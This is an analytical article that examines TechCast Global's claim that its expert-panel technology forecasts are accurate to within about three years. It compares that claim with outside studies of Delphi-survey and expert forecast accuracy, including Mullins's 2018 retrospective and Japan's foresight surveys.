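# TechCast Global's forecast accuracy: its own claims and the outside evidence

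## How TechCast makes a forecast, and what it would mean for one to be accurate

TechCast is a technology forecasting project that William Halal, a management professor at George Washington University, founded to estimate when new technologies will enter everyday use. It has also been called the TechCast Project and TechCast Global. It asks a panel of experts for dates, pools their answers, and publishes a "most likely year" for each technology, along with an estimate of its eventual market. Its best-known claim is that its forecasts are accurate to within about three years. TechCast has used that figure for more than one quantity, so checking the claim requires knowing how TechCast makes a forecast and what would count as a miss.

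The forecasting began before the website. *The GWU Forecast of Emerging Technologies* (Halal, Kull and Leffmann, 1999) reported four rounds of surveys over the preceding eight years, so the first was around 1990. The surveys covered 85 technologies, from farming to space, and asked a panel to estimate the year each would occur, its probability, the size of its market, and the nation that would lead. Halal launched the online system, TechCast, in 1998, according to *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a review by a committee of the US National Academies' National Research Council. By the time of that review, TechCast had produced forecasts in 70 technology areas.

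TechCast's current status is unclear. In 2021 it supported *Technology Vectors*, a briefing from AFCEA, an association for people in military and government information technology, and Halal led the section on artificial intelligence. In November 2026 Independent Voter News described him on its author page, *William E. Halal, Ph.D*, as a professor emeritus and the founder of the TechCast Project, but did not say whether the panel still takes surveys.

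### From a staff scan to a published date

A slide deck by Halal (2016), *IT, Digital Economy, and Global Change*, breaks TechCast's forecasting process into four steps. Its forecast for artificial intelligence is a useful example of them.

Nine staff editors first look for topics by scanning the internet, periodicals and research literature, going to conferences and interviewing people. They then choose which technologies the panel of experts will forecast.

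The editors then write a background analysis for each topic, covering current adoption, market size, other people's forecasts, and the trends that help or hinder the technology. Halal, Kolber and Davies (2016), in *Forecasts of AI and Future Jobs in 2030*, say they deliberately include obstacles such as politics, high costs and social resistance. The highlights for artificial intelligence showed a market growing from $1 billion in 1993 to $21 billion in 2007 and listed products such as Siri and IBM's Watson. They also cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a $1,000 computer would have the power of a brain by 2020.

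Experts read the analysis online and enter three estimates: when the technology will reach adoption, how large its market will be, and how confident they are in their forecast. Halal and colleagues describe the experts' job as resolving whatever uncertainty the data leave. Experts are no longer asked about probability, which matters a little because an expert who doubts that a technology will ever catch on has no obvious way to say so except by naming a very late year or reporting low confidence.

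Finally, software pools the answers. The pooled forecast for artificial intelligence in 2016 was that "weak AI", software that handles particular tasks without matching human intelligence in general, would replace routine knowledge work around 2025, give or take six years. The forecast also put the market at about $700 billion at saturation.

Halal's slides also give figures for how much uncertainty each stage removes. In them, uncertainty starts at 100%, the background data remove 30–40% of it, and the experts remove another 30–40%, leaving about 30%. The slide gives no unit for uncertainty and no way of measuring it, so these percentages are better read as a rough illustration of the process than as a measured result.

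The survey never closes, and each new answer automatically updates the published forecast, as the National Research Council explains. This keeps the site current but makes the forecast's accuracy harder to measure. Suppose the panel says 2010, then moves to 2015, then settles on 2019 a year before the technology arrives in 2020. The forecast was off by ten years if we score the original version, but by only one if we score the last. A fair check needs a dated copy of each forecast and a record of how many years ahead the predicted date was.

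Accounts of TechCast put its panel at 100 experts in 2010, 130 in May 2016 and 150 in December 2016. They are volunteers, some invited and some self-nominated, and about half of the 2010 panel came from outside the United States. A particular forecast can draw on only part of the panel. When Halal and colleagues surveyed their 150 experts about jobs in 2030, 53 completed the survey.

### What counts as arrival

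A technology can take decades to get from the laboratory to a first sale, and decades more to reach ordinary users, so a forecast that gives a year without specifying the stage is hard to prove wrong. TechCast usually forecasts when a technology will reach 30% adoption, which it calls "arrival". In an article on technology strategy, Halal describes this as the level at which breakthroughs enter mainstream use and new markets usually take off. Most e-commerce was at 10–15% at the time, so it had not yet arrived by this standard, even though online shops were already familiar.

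The threshold is a strength of the method, but it doesn't specify what the 30% is a share of. Electric cars will make up 30% of new sales years before they make up 30% of the cars on the road, because people keep cars for a long time. A forecaster who hasn't chosen between the two can later pick whichever makes the forecast look more accurate. In AFCEA's briefing, TechCast estimates that the new construction methods account for about 10% of *manufacturing* today and forecasts that 3D-printed modular units will make up 30% of new *construction* by the mid-2020s. Because these are shares of different things, the current figure doesn't show how far the technology still has to go.

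The wording of forecasts also varies. The slides from May 2016 forecast that weak AI would replace "routine knowledge work" around 2025, but give no percentage. That December, Halal and colleagues restated the forecast as the replacement of 30% of such work, though somebody would still have to decide what routine knowledge work is and count it. Other targets do not use 30%. The slides also forecast that half the world would be on the internet by 2019, plus or minus two years, which is far easier to score because one can look up the number of internet users.

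### A Delphi survey without the rounds

Halal (2013) calls TechCast an "online Delphi system" in *Forecasting the Technology Revolution*. A Delphi survey collects opinions from experts without gathering them in one room. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s, and the National Research Council notes that it is still widely used.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes three features of the classic version of the method. First, participants answer anonymously, so that a dominant person cannot sway the group. Second, they answer in successive rounds, and between rounds the organisers show them a controlled summary, typically the median and the quartiles (the values that mark off the middle half of the answers). Participants can then revise their answers. Third, the group's opinion is a statistic, such as the median of the last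 round, so nobody has to agree to it and the answers of a minority who hold out still count.

Like Delphi, TechCast uses a remote questionnaire and pools the answers statistically. It also lets experts comment on one another's predictions, which is a kind of feedback. But it lacks Delphi's sequence of rounds, in which everyone answers, sees the same summary and answers again. It is probably closest to the "real-time Delphi", which *Delphi variants*, a guide from the German university of education PH Gmünd, describes as an online survey without structured rounds.

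The background analysis is another, perhaps larger, departure from Dalkey's experiments. His participants had only what they already knew and the feedback from earlier rounds, while TechCast's experts all read the same briefing, which includes other people's forecasts, before they give a date. A good briefing should improve their answers, but a misleading one will push them all the same way, and their agreement will then look like independent confirmation even though much of it comes from the briefing.

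### Three things that "plus or minus three years" could describe

KMWorld's *The Future of the Future*, a column on the project, shows how easily different meanings of accuracy can be confused. Within a few paragraphs, it describes results as replicable within three years, gives standard deviations averaging 4.3 years, and mentions several forecast developments that arrived roughly within a three-year band, although these figures bear on different questions.

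*Spread* is how far the experts differ from each other about one technology, usually given as a standard deviation. *Repeatability* is how closely a later survey reproduces the forecast of an earlier one. *Timing error* is how far the forecast lay from what happened:

timing error = actual year − forecast year

A positive result means that the technology came later than forecast, and a negative one that it came earlier. Dropping the sign gives the absolute error, the size of the miss in either direction. For *n* forecasts whose technologies have arrived, the average miss is

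mean absolute error = (|A₁ − F₁| + |A₂ − F₂| + … + |Aₙ − Fₙ|) / n

where each *A* is an actual year and each *F* a forecast year. It is worth keeping the signed average as well. A panel that is four years early half the time and four years late the other half has an average signed error of zero and an average absolute error of four years.

In a hypothetical 2005 survey, five experts predict that a technology will reach 30% adoption in 2014, 2015, 2015, 2015 and 2016. A second survey three years later gives 2015, 2016, 2016, 2016 and 2017. The technology reaches that level in 2025.

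| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in 2005 | Standard deviation of the five answers | 0.7 years |
| Repeatability | 2016 − 2015, the two survey averages | 1 year |
| Timing error of the 2005 forecast | 2025 − 2015 | 10 years |

The experts agree closely and give almost the same answers when asked again, but they are wrong by ten years. Someone could have measured their agreement and consistency in 2008, before the outcome was known. TechCast can also calculate the band it prints beside a date before the outcome is known. For example, the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit organisation, carries a TechCast forecast that virtual reality will reach mainstream adoption about 2023, plus three years or minus one. That band cannot have come from the forecast's own timing error, because the event had not yet happened.

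The spread of a group's estimates is some guide to its error. Dalkey tested the connection with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who estimated almanac facts such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Question by question, the correlation between the group's spread and its error was only 0.26, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. But average error rose roughly in a straight line as spread increased. Wide disagreement is therefore a reasonable warning of error across many questions, but close agreement on any one question is weak evidence that the answer is accurate. Students guessing at known facts may not behave like engineers predicting the dates of inventions, although Dalkey thought that short-range predictions followed much the same pattern.

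He also found that the groups missed by more than they would have if each answer had been a random draw from a distribution centred on the truth, so their members shared a bias. Averaging reduces only the errors that experts don't share, whereas KMWorld's column, which accepts that experts may be biased, expects the biases to cancel out. If 100 experts err independently around the right year, with a standard deviation of four years, their average will typically miss by about 4/√100, or 0.4 years. But if all 100 also underestimate how long regulators will take by six years, the average keeps that six-year error, however many experts with the same bias are added.

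Repeatability has the same weakness. Dalkey compared it to the reproducibility of an experiment, in that another analyst using different experts ought to get a similar answer. That is a fair demand, since a panel that gave 2015 one month and 2035 the next would be useless. Yet two surveys can share a mistake, especially when both panels read briefings from the same staff. And if a technology stalls in the years between two surveys, a good panel ought to change its date, which will count against its repeatability.

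### The forecasts that have not come true

Even a correctly calculated average error can mislead, because only a technology that has arrived has a timing error to average.

A hypothetical panel forecasts that 20 technologies will arrive in 2015. By the end of 2024, eight have arrived, with an average absolute error of two years, and 12 have not. "Our forecasts were off by two years on average" would be true of the eight but badly misleading about all 20. The other 12 can arrive in 2025 at the earliest, so each will be at least ten years late. The average error across all 20 is therefore at least (8 × 2 + 12 × 10) / 20, or 6.8 years.

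The *realization rate* takes every forecast into account, including those whose event has not happened. It is the share of all forecasts made whose event has happened, on time or not. In this example it is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The *success rate* is the share of checked forecasts whose event happened within a stated window around the forecast year. With a window of three years, it is also 40% here if the checker looks at all 20 forecasts. A checker who starts from a list of events that have happened will look at only eight forecasts and report a success rate of 100%.

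The realization rate and the success rate diverge as more technologies arrive late. If six of the missing technologies arrive in 2027, the realization rate rises to 70%, the success rate stays at 40%, and the average error among arrivals rises from 2 years to 6.3 years. The average error rises without any new forecasts because the earlier figure excluded technologies that had not yet arrived.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes a check in which eight experts graded 100 forecasts on a five-point scale. The middle grade was "Not Yet", for predictions that might still occur, and a forecast needed a better average grade than that to count as accurate. With this scale, the experts could keep an overdue forecast in the total without calling it impossible. Forecasts that are not yet due need different treatment, because a list with many distant dates will have a low realization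 rate for years even if every date is right. The time axis on Halal's 2016 chart, for example, runs to 2040.

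## TechCast's case that its forecasts are right to within three years

The earliest evidence TechCast offered for its reliability came from comparing its forecasts with each other. In their paper on the first four survey rounds, Halal and colleagues used this comparison to estimate the "range of variance", which presumably means how far a technology's date moved between surveys. A library record lists the paper as Halal, Kull and Leffmann (1998), *The George Washington University forecast of emerging technologies*, in volume 59 of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Some other listings date it a year later. The record gives the period covered as 2001–2030, so hardly any of the technologies were due when the paper came out, and Halal and colleagues had little except earlier forecasts to compare the new ones with.

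How strict that comparison is depends on which rounds it uses. Four rounds in eight years, if evenly spaced, are about 2.7 years apart. If the panel always predicted that a technology was ten years away, the predicted date would move about 2.7 years later each round. A comparison of successive rounds would then show the forecast as repeatable to within three years, but comparing the first round with the last would show that the date had slipped by eight years.

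Some forecast dates moved by much more than three years. *All in a day's work*, an article in the trucking magazine FleetOwner about the project's 2000 forecast, picked out three changes since 1998. Fuel-cell vehicles had moved from 2016 to 2010, the routine use of expert systems (software that helps people make specialist decisions) from 2010 to 2012, and e-commerce from 2018 to 2004. These revisions average 7.3 years, and the panel made them within about two years. The magazine chose them because they were interesting, so the typical revision was probably smaller. Still, if TechCast's repeated forecasts agree to within three years, they can do so only on average, with some very large exceptions.

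### The three-year figure appears

Halal gave a figure for the claim in his KMWorld column. The column is undated, but Halal probably wrote it in 2005 or 2006. Its opening closely matches that of *Technology's Promise* (Halal, 2006), a report for the World Future Society. He also wrote in the column that TechCast had used the method for 15 years, and the first survey was around 1990.

He answered the question of accuracy with the mix of figures described earlier. The three-year variation among forecasts appears to measure how repeatable they are, and the 4.3-year standard deviation probably measures how much the experts disagreed. Only the "several" arrivals concern what happened.

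*Technology's Promise* supports that reading of the 4.3 years. Six of its forecasts carry a plus-or-minus figure: two years for biometric security, four for artificial organs, and five each for alternative energy, quantum computers, a cancer cure and automated highways. Those figures also average 4.3 years. The match could be chance, since there are only six forecasts, but it suggests that the bands TechCast prints beside its dates reflect how much the experts disagreed, not how far past forecasts missed.

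The arrivals are the right kind of evidence, but the column offers very little of it. Halal didn't name the technologies, give their forecast or actual arrival years, or say how many others had been due by then. Even so, he went further in *Technology's Promise*, predicting that most technologies would arrive roughly as forecast, though some might not work out.

### From "plus or minus three" to "+1/-3"

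In the abstract of *Online learning systems* (Halal, 2008), a paper on using systems like TechCast to pool expert knowledge, Halal suggested that formal studies could measure the benefits and drawbacks. He was writing about such systems in general, which produce more than forecast dates. The abstract doesn't mention any existing formal study of how accurate those dates were.

A few years later, in his article on technology strategy, Halal conceded that no forecast can be really accurate, but said that "validation studies" had confirmed that TechCast's estimates put decision-makers in the right ballpark. He didn't name the studies. In the sentence before this claim, he offered the National Research Council's review as an endorsement, and in the sentence after it, he said forecasters can predict technological change "rather accurately".

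The abstract of Halal's 2013 paper, *Forecasting the Technology Revolution*, the obvious place to look for the studies, mentions no comparison of forecasts with outcomes and gives no accuracy figure. According to the abstract, the paper presents TechCast's latest forecasts for strategic technologies and their expected impacts. It also gives broad timetables for economic and social change, including an economic upturn, and examples of how organisations plan around technology. It ends by analysing forecasting as one of many methods for reducing uncertainty.

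Yet Halal and colleagues cited this paper in December 2016 when they described TechCast's work as "validated for accuracy", with an average error band of about +1/-3 years "at 10 years out". Halal's slides from May 2016 give the same +1/-3 as an average error but don't mention the ten-year horizon. Neither the article nor the slides give the number of forecasts used to calculate the figure.

The +1/-3 figure is hard to interpret because an average error should be a single number. Perhaps the misses in one direction averaged one year and those in the other averaged three, in which case the overall average lies between the two. Or perhaps +1/-3 is a range that contained most of the outcomes, in which case the reader needs to know what share of them it contained.

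The meaning of the plus and minus signs is also unclear. Minus three means that technologies arrived three years early if TechCast subtracts the forecast year from the actual year, but three years late if it subtracts the actual year from the forecast year. The virtual reality forecast on the Lifeboat Foundation's site reverses the figures, with a range of plus three years or minus one around its date. If TechCast based that range on its past errors, minus three means three years late, and technologies tend to arrive later than it forecasts.

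Either way, +1/-3 years is much narrower than the bands on some of the forecasts. In the same 2016 slides, the forecast for weak AI is nine years ahead, with a band of six years on each side.

In an interview with the Visioneers Network, recorded after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Halal said he thought TechCast had done "an admirable job" of forecasting breakthroughs. He gave no figures for its accuracy but mentioned its awards and the attention it had received, including a full page in The Washington Post.

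### The argument behind the number

At its strongest, Halal's case in KMWorld is reasonable, and it rests on more than the technologies that have already arrived. Nobody can know when a breakthrough will come, so the fair comparison is with what a manager would otherwise use, such as a hunch or one consultant's opinion. TechCast starts from published evidence and then asks 100 people, some inclined to hype and some to caution, whose biases should largely cancel. Over 15 years the panel's members, the technologies' prospects and general conditions all changed, yet the dates varied by only about three years. A method that merely recorded the quirks of a few people or the mood of one year would have produced dates that varied much more. The results also held up well against parallel studies that other people had done for other purposes. Halal estimates that the process cuts uncertainty to 20–30%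 of its starting level. That is enough for many decisions, because a company planning ahead mostly needs to know whether a technology is five years away or 25.

The changing panel is weaker support than it sounds, because replacing experts with others from the same pool should hardly move the forecast date, whether the date is right or wrong. Suppose the experts' answers have a standard deviation of 4.3 years, and two panels of 100 come from the same pool with no members in common. Their averages will typically differ by 4.3 × √(2/100), or about 0.6 years. With 25 people in each panel, the difference is about 1.2 years. A harder test would recruit the second panel in a different way and have different editors brief it.

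The parallel studies have a similar problem. The experts' briefing includes other people's forecasts, so some agreement with them is built in.

Dalkey's experiments gave one reason to doubt that biases cancel out, since his groups shared biases that averaging could not remove. The +1/-3 figure is another, because if the biases had cancelled, the misses should fall about equally on either side of the forecast date, and they are lopsided by three to one.

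Halal said that TechCast had found the 20–30% figure "through experience", but he didn't define the unit. A band of three years on each side is six years wide, which is 30% of a 20-year horizon and 20% of a 30-year one, and *Technology's Promise* forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the percentage restates the three-year claim and can't count as further evidence for it.

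The ballpark argument is the strongest, because an approximate date is plainly enough for some decisions. A university wondering whether online teaching will matter in the 2010s or the 2030s can tolerate an error of three years. But Halal's own examples in the strategy article leave less room for error. The Flip, a popular camcorder, lost its market after smartphones with good video appeared in 2008, and Halal concluded that companies must act quickly or lose product lines. A forecast that was three years late would have been useless to the Flip's maker. The acceptable error also has to be set in advance, or any miss can count as close enough.

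### Counting only what has arrived

The arrivals are the only part of the KMWorld case that compares forecasts with events, so it matters how TechCast counted them. Suppose a panel forecasts that ten technologies will arrive in 2010, and someone checks at the end of 2013. Four have arrived, in 2008, 2009, 2011 and 2012, missing the forecast date by an average of 1.5 years. The checker could truthfully report that several technologies had arrived, all within three years of their forecast dates, even though the other six had not arrived.

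The other six have not arrived. If they all arrive in 2020, each will be ten years late, and the average for all ten will be (6 + 60) / 10, or 6.6 years.

By the end of 2013, the checker could already have counted each of the missing six as at least four years late, which would have doubled the average.

| What the checker counts | Calculation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| The four arrivals, at the end of 2013 | 6 / 4 | 1.5 years |
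| All ten, at the end of 2013 | (6 + 6 × 4) / 10 | At least 3.0 years |
| All ten, once the six arrive in 2020 | (6 + 6 × 10) / 10 | 6.6 years |

The date of the check also limits how late an arrival can be. A technology that was due in 2010 and had arrived by the end of 2013 was at most three years late, so "within three years" holds on the late side however bad the panel is. The check date doesn't limit how early an arrival can be in the same way, so a list of arrivals will tend to make a panel's technologies look early. If TechCast's minus sign means early, this effect alone could produce a lopsided figure like +1/-3.

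Halal's column could have had the same problem. By 2006, a technology that the panel had expected in 2003 could be on the list of arrivals only if it was no more than three years late. He may have kept a separate count of overdue technologies, but the column doesn't include one.

### The first date or the last

TechCast's constant updating can also make the error look small. Halal has presented the updating as a strength. In 2000 he admitted that the project's estimates were fallible, but FleetOwner quoted him as saying it had "largely overcome the limitations of forecasting" because it tracked technologies as they developed. By 2006 the panel was repeating the process every few months.

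In the example of ten technologies, suppose the panel kept pushing back its dates for the six late ones, and its last estimate, made in 2018, was that they would arrive in 2019. They arrive in 2020, so the last estimate for each is off by one year, while the original forecast was off by ten. Using the last estimates lowers the average error for all ten technologies from 6.6 years to (6 + 6) / 10, or 1.2 years, even though the original forecasts were no more accurate.

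A forecaster who knew nothing could exploit this. Suppose he announces every January that each technology on his list is three years away. When one arrives, his latest forecast will be off by no more than three years, so he can truthfully say that every arrival came within three years of his forecast.

The latest forecast isn't always the most accurate, either. In 2000 the panel forecast that half of all goods sold in the United States would be sold electronically by 2004. In his strategy article, written in 2010 or later, Halal put most e-commerce at 10–15% adoption. Adoption is a looser measure than a share of all goods sold, but the figure leaves little doubt that 2004 was far too early. The panel's 1998 forecast of 2018 was probably closer.

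Updating can also postpone a forecast's date indefinitely. In the Visioneers Network interview, Halal said TechCast's work pointed to a "global consciousness" around 2030, give or take five years, with a probability of about 50%. Halal's later book *One World?* moved the date to around 2033, with the same five-year margin, and raised the probability to 65%. The new date falls within the original range, so the forecast looks stable. Nobody can score either version without a measurable threshold for global consciousness.

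The phrase "at 10 years out" is therefore the most useful part of what Halal and colleagues wrote in 2016, because it specifies how far ahead the forecasts were made and so rules out scoring last-minute revisions. To calculate such a figure, TechCast would have needed dated copies of forecasts made ten years before the predicted year, and its survey rounds from the 1990s should have supplied some. Anyone else repeating the calculation would need those forecasts, the year each technology arrived, and a list of the technologies that still hadn't arrived.

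## How outside researchers score expert technology forecasts, and what they find

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) assembled a record of this kind for other people's forecasts. Open Philanthropy commissioned the study from Bryce Space and Technology, the consultancy where Mullins worked, to learn which long-range forecasts to rely on when choosing what to fund.

Open Philanthropy picked 17 documents that looked at least ten years ahead. One of them only cited forecasts from elsewhere, so Mullins's team worked from the other 16. They extracted 769 forecasts and discarded eight that were too vague or conditional to score. For the rest, they looked for at least two independent sources on whether the event had happened, and when. A senior analyst then checked the result. About 15% of the verified forecasts rely on a single source, usually because only one body,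 such as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, publishes the data.

The team settled 435 of the 761 usable forecasts and ran out of time or evidence for the others. This weakens the study because a forecast about an obscure technology that never appeared is probably harder to check than a forecast of a population figure.

### The 30% rule

Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span, on either side of the predicted year. If *M* is the year someone made the forecast, *F* the predicted year and *A* the actual year, the test is

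|A − F| ≤ 0.3 × (F − M)

If a forecast gave its own range of dates, that range replaced the 30%. Events that had not happened counted as failures, so overdue technologies stayed in the total.

| Forecast made | Largest miss that counts as a success |
|---|---|
| 5 years ahead | 1.5 years |
| 10 years ahead | 3 years |
| 20 years ahead | 6 years |
| 30 years ahead | 9 years |

A fixed error band can mislead because it is more lenient for short-range forecasts than for long-range ones. TechCast's claimed three-year band matches the 30% rule at ten years, but it is twice as wide as the rule allows at five years and half as wide at 20. The first row illustrates the five-year case, although the 2018 study has no forecasts of that length.

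Mullins's ten-year forecasts are a useful comparison for TechCast, though only a rough one, because they cover subjects such as population and the economy as well as technology. Across all methods, 16 of 47 forecasts (34%) succeeded. The rest missed by more than the permitted margin, usually three years, or never came true.

The success rate was about the same for longer forecasts, at 33% for 11–20 years and 36% beyond 20. Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the rule allows bigger misses at longer horizons, so we would expect a steady success rate if the typical miss grew with the length of the forecast.

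Mullins estimated how often random guesses would succeed by assuming that an event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. A ten-year forecast has a window of seven calendar years (the predicted year and three on each side), so a guess has a 7/59, or 12%, chance of success. Averaged over forecasts of one to 36 years, the chance is 21%. But the study excluded forecasts of less than ten years, which have the narrowest windows, so the average over ten to 36 years, about 25%, seems a fairer baseline.

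### Experts against trend lines

Expert forecasts succeeded in 10 of 61 cases, or 16%. Forecasts that extended a quantitative trend succeeded in 38 of 80, or 48%. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the two methods were equally good.

Mullins also concluded that every method beat a random guess, but the results don't show this for the experts. Mullins tested whether each method was worse than guessing, and the lack of clear evidence that the experts were worse doesn't mean they were better. After Mullins removed three extreme misses, the experts' success rate was 17%, still below the 21% baseline.

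The expert forecasts that came true were also poorly timed. Excluding extreme misses, the 19 whose events had happened were off by ten years on average, compared with 5.4 years for the 52 trend forecasts whose events had happened.

The events tended to happen earlier than the experts forecast, by about six years on average. Some of that difference may reflect how the graders read the forecasts. One forecast from 1964 was that the military would use a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's team suspected that they were misinterpreting forecasts like this one, since the experts presumably knew what already existed.

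The bigger problem is that all but one of the 61 expert forecasts appear to come from a single report, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, an early Delphi exercise that RAND published in 1964. The 16% is essentially the record of that one exercise, and later panels could be much better or worse.

The trend forecasts also had easier subjects. Half of them were United Nations projections of urban and rural population, which usually changes gradually and has a long statistical record to extend. A panel predicting when an invention will arrive has much less evidence to use. But easier subjects can't explain the whole gap. NASA's *Outlook for Space* used quantitative trends to forecast technology, and 19 of its 28 forecasts succeeded, although most of them needed a moderate amount of interpretation to score.

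In an earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also found quantitative methods the most accurate. But expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened, so the researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This conclusion is unfavourable to TechCast, because its main product is a predicted date.

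Mullins co-wrote the 2013 paper, but the 2018 data don't support the favourable half of its conclusion. With the extreme misses put back in, the predicted events had happened by the time of the check for 22 of the 61 expert forecasts (36%) and 54 of the 80 trend forecasts (68%). The experts did worse than the trend forecasts at predicting whether events would happen, as well as when, though again most of this evidence comes from one RAND report.

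### Japan's surveys

Japan has produced much more evidence. About every five years since 1971, it has surveyed experts in two Delphi rounds on how science and technology will develop over the following 30 years. The first survey covered 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149.

*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how 12 panels graded the first five surveys. The panels judged that about 70% of the topics had come true, at least in part. They didn't compare predicted years with actual ones, because the actual year was often hard to determine. The 70% is therefore a realization rate that doesn't account for timing, which makes it hard to compare with the experts' much lower score in Mullins's study.

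Most of the 70% is also partial. Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), gives the status of each survey's topics about 20 years later:

| Survey | Graded in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
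| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey, but the experts didn't necessarily get worse. The institute notes that from the third survey on, more topics were about whether a technology would spread through society. This is hard to judge, so graders often choose "partly". TechCast's 30% adoption threshold reduces this difficulty if someone can measure adoption.

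The institute later graded topics from the fifth to seventh surveys and reported the results in *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023). It checked 1,596 topics against press releases and news reports, then asked experts about those it couldn't settle. Again, about 70% had been realized, fully or partly.

Some individual failures are more informative than the percentages. For example, each time a survey asked experts when it would be possible to prevent cancer from spreading through the body, they gave a later date.

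By contrast, the experts predicted cloning too late. In the sixth survey, they expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015, but researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, shortly after the experts answered. Yokoo blames the practice of publishing the median answer, which can hide a minority who see a breakthrough coming. TechCast also pools its experts' dates, so its forecasts can hide such a minority too.

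Other forecasts failed because a different technology met the same need. Respondents to the fifth survey expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to reach almost every country by 2004, but an alternative technology overtook it. The graders cited alternative technologies as the reason for around 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys. A company using the ISDN forecast would have been broadly right to plan for better international communications, but wrong to invest in ISDN equipment.

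### A quarter of transport forecasts

In *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation*, Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues (2026) analysed 647 observations on 167 transport topics, ranging from high-speed rail to autonomous vehicles, from Japan's 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys. Only about 25% of the forecasts had come true, according to HSE University's own account, *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*. Forecasts for aviation and rail were the least accurate.

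The transport study's accuracy of about 25% is much lower than 70%, but transport was already one of the weaker fields in Yokoo's review, and the 70% includes partial successes. The transport study may also have taken timing into account, since it reports an accuracy of 26.4% for the first Delphi round and 23.4% for the second. If both rounds covered the same topics, as they normally do, the same number came true in each, so the scores could differ only if the predicted dates mattered. HSE University doesn't give the permitted error, however, so the 25% can't be compared directly with Mullins's 16% or TechCast's three years.

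The researchers found a "forecastability pit" in the middle of a technology's development. Forecasts were least accurate for technologies that were just entering practical use or going through their first improvements, and much more accurate for those still in research or already spreading.

Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, suggests that technologies midway through development are hard to forecast for commercial reasons. Several designs may work, as with battery and hydrogen cars, and the experts have to guess which will sell. This matters for TechCast, because a panel that predicts when a new product will reach 30% adoption will often be forecasting technologies at this stage.

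### Whether a second round helps

The drop from 26.4% to 23.4% is awkward for Delphi's defenders, since the second round is supposed to improve the answers. Olesia Maibakh, another of the researchers, suggests that feedback can push experts to conform and so suppress unusual answers that might have been right. But if the 647 observations split evenly between the rounds, the drop amounts to only about ten forecasts, which could easily be chance. It is better evidence that the second round didn't help much than that it made the forecasts worse.

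Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, found a related problem in five national surveys from Japan, Germany, the UK and Russia. The experts' ratings of each topic's importance shifted systematically between rounds. In most cases their answers also varied more in the second round than in the first, so the feedback generally failed to bring them closer to agreement. These results are evidence about how much the experts agreed, not how accurate their forecasts were.

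Not every survey shows the same pattern. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that repeating the questions narrowed the range of predicted dates to around five years for about half the topics. The median date changed for only about 20% of topics, usually to a date two or three years later.

For TechCast, which has no formal rounds, these results are mildly reassuring. It probably doesn't lose much accuracy by leaving out the second round.

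### The case for expert panels

The evidence for Delphi is stronger than the record so far suggests, but most of it concerns short-term questions. Supporters often cite Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review, in which Delphi groups usually beat other kinds of groups. *The future of blockchain-enabled tokenization in infrastructure investment and development* (2022), for instance, cites the review to support the claim that properly run Delphi studies forecast more accurately than conventional surveys.

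*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which reviews methods that AI developers could borrow from other industries, cites Rowe and Wright more cautiously. It says Delphi is potentially fairly accurate, but that much may depend on how detailed the feedback is and on the experts' knowledge and forecasting skill. It adds that there seems to be only one study of Delphi's long-term accuracy, and advises against taking the results at face value.

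There are good reasons to doubt that success with short-term forecasts carries over to forecasts decades ahead. In an experiment like Dalkey's, which used almanac questions, some participants may roughly know the answer, and feedback can draw the others towards it. But nobody on a panel knows the arrival date of a technology that is 15 years away, which may depend on laws that nobody has drafted and competitors that don't yet exist. Experts also learn little from their mistakes when they have to wait 15 years to discover them.

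*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* provides the best long-range evidence in the experts' favour. This 2018 paper assessed forecasts that several authors made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and found their accuracy "respectably high". Accuracy was higher still when a forecast counted as right for naming a promising direction that had since made significant progress. That standard may be enough for planning a military research budget, but it is much easier to meet than getting the year right.

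The eight-expert check described earlier gives a more middling result. Richard Albright assembled the panel to grade 100 predictions from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and it judged about 45% of them accurate (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the predictions, so they were almost certainly overconfident.

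It is harder to say whether 45% is a good score, because the check had no baseline. The list ranged from the widespread use of computers in business to human hibernation, and nobody had asked other informed people in 1967 how likely each item was. Mullins scored 32 forecasts from the same book under the 30% rule, and 12 of them (38%) succeeded.

A more recent test compared experts with people chosen for their forecasting record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", who had already proved accurate on earlier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including some about AI benchmarks and other measures of AI progress, as the institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

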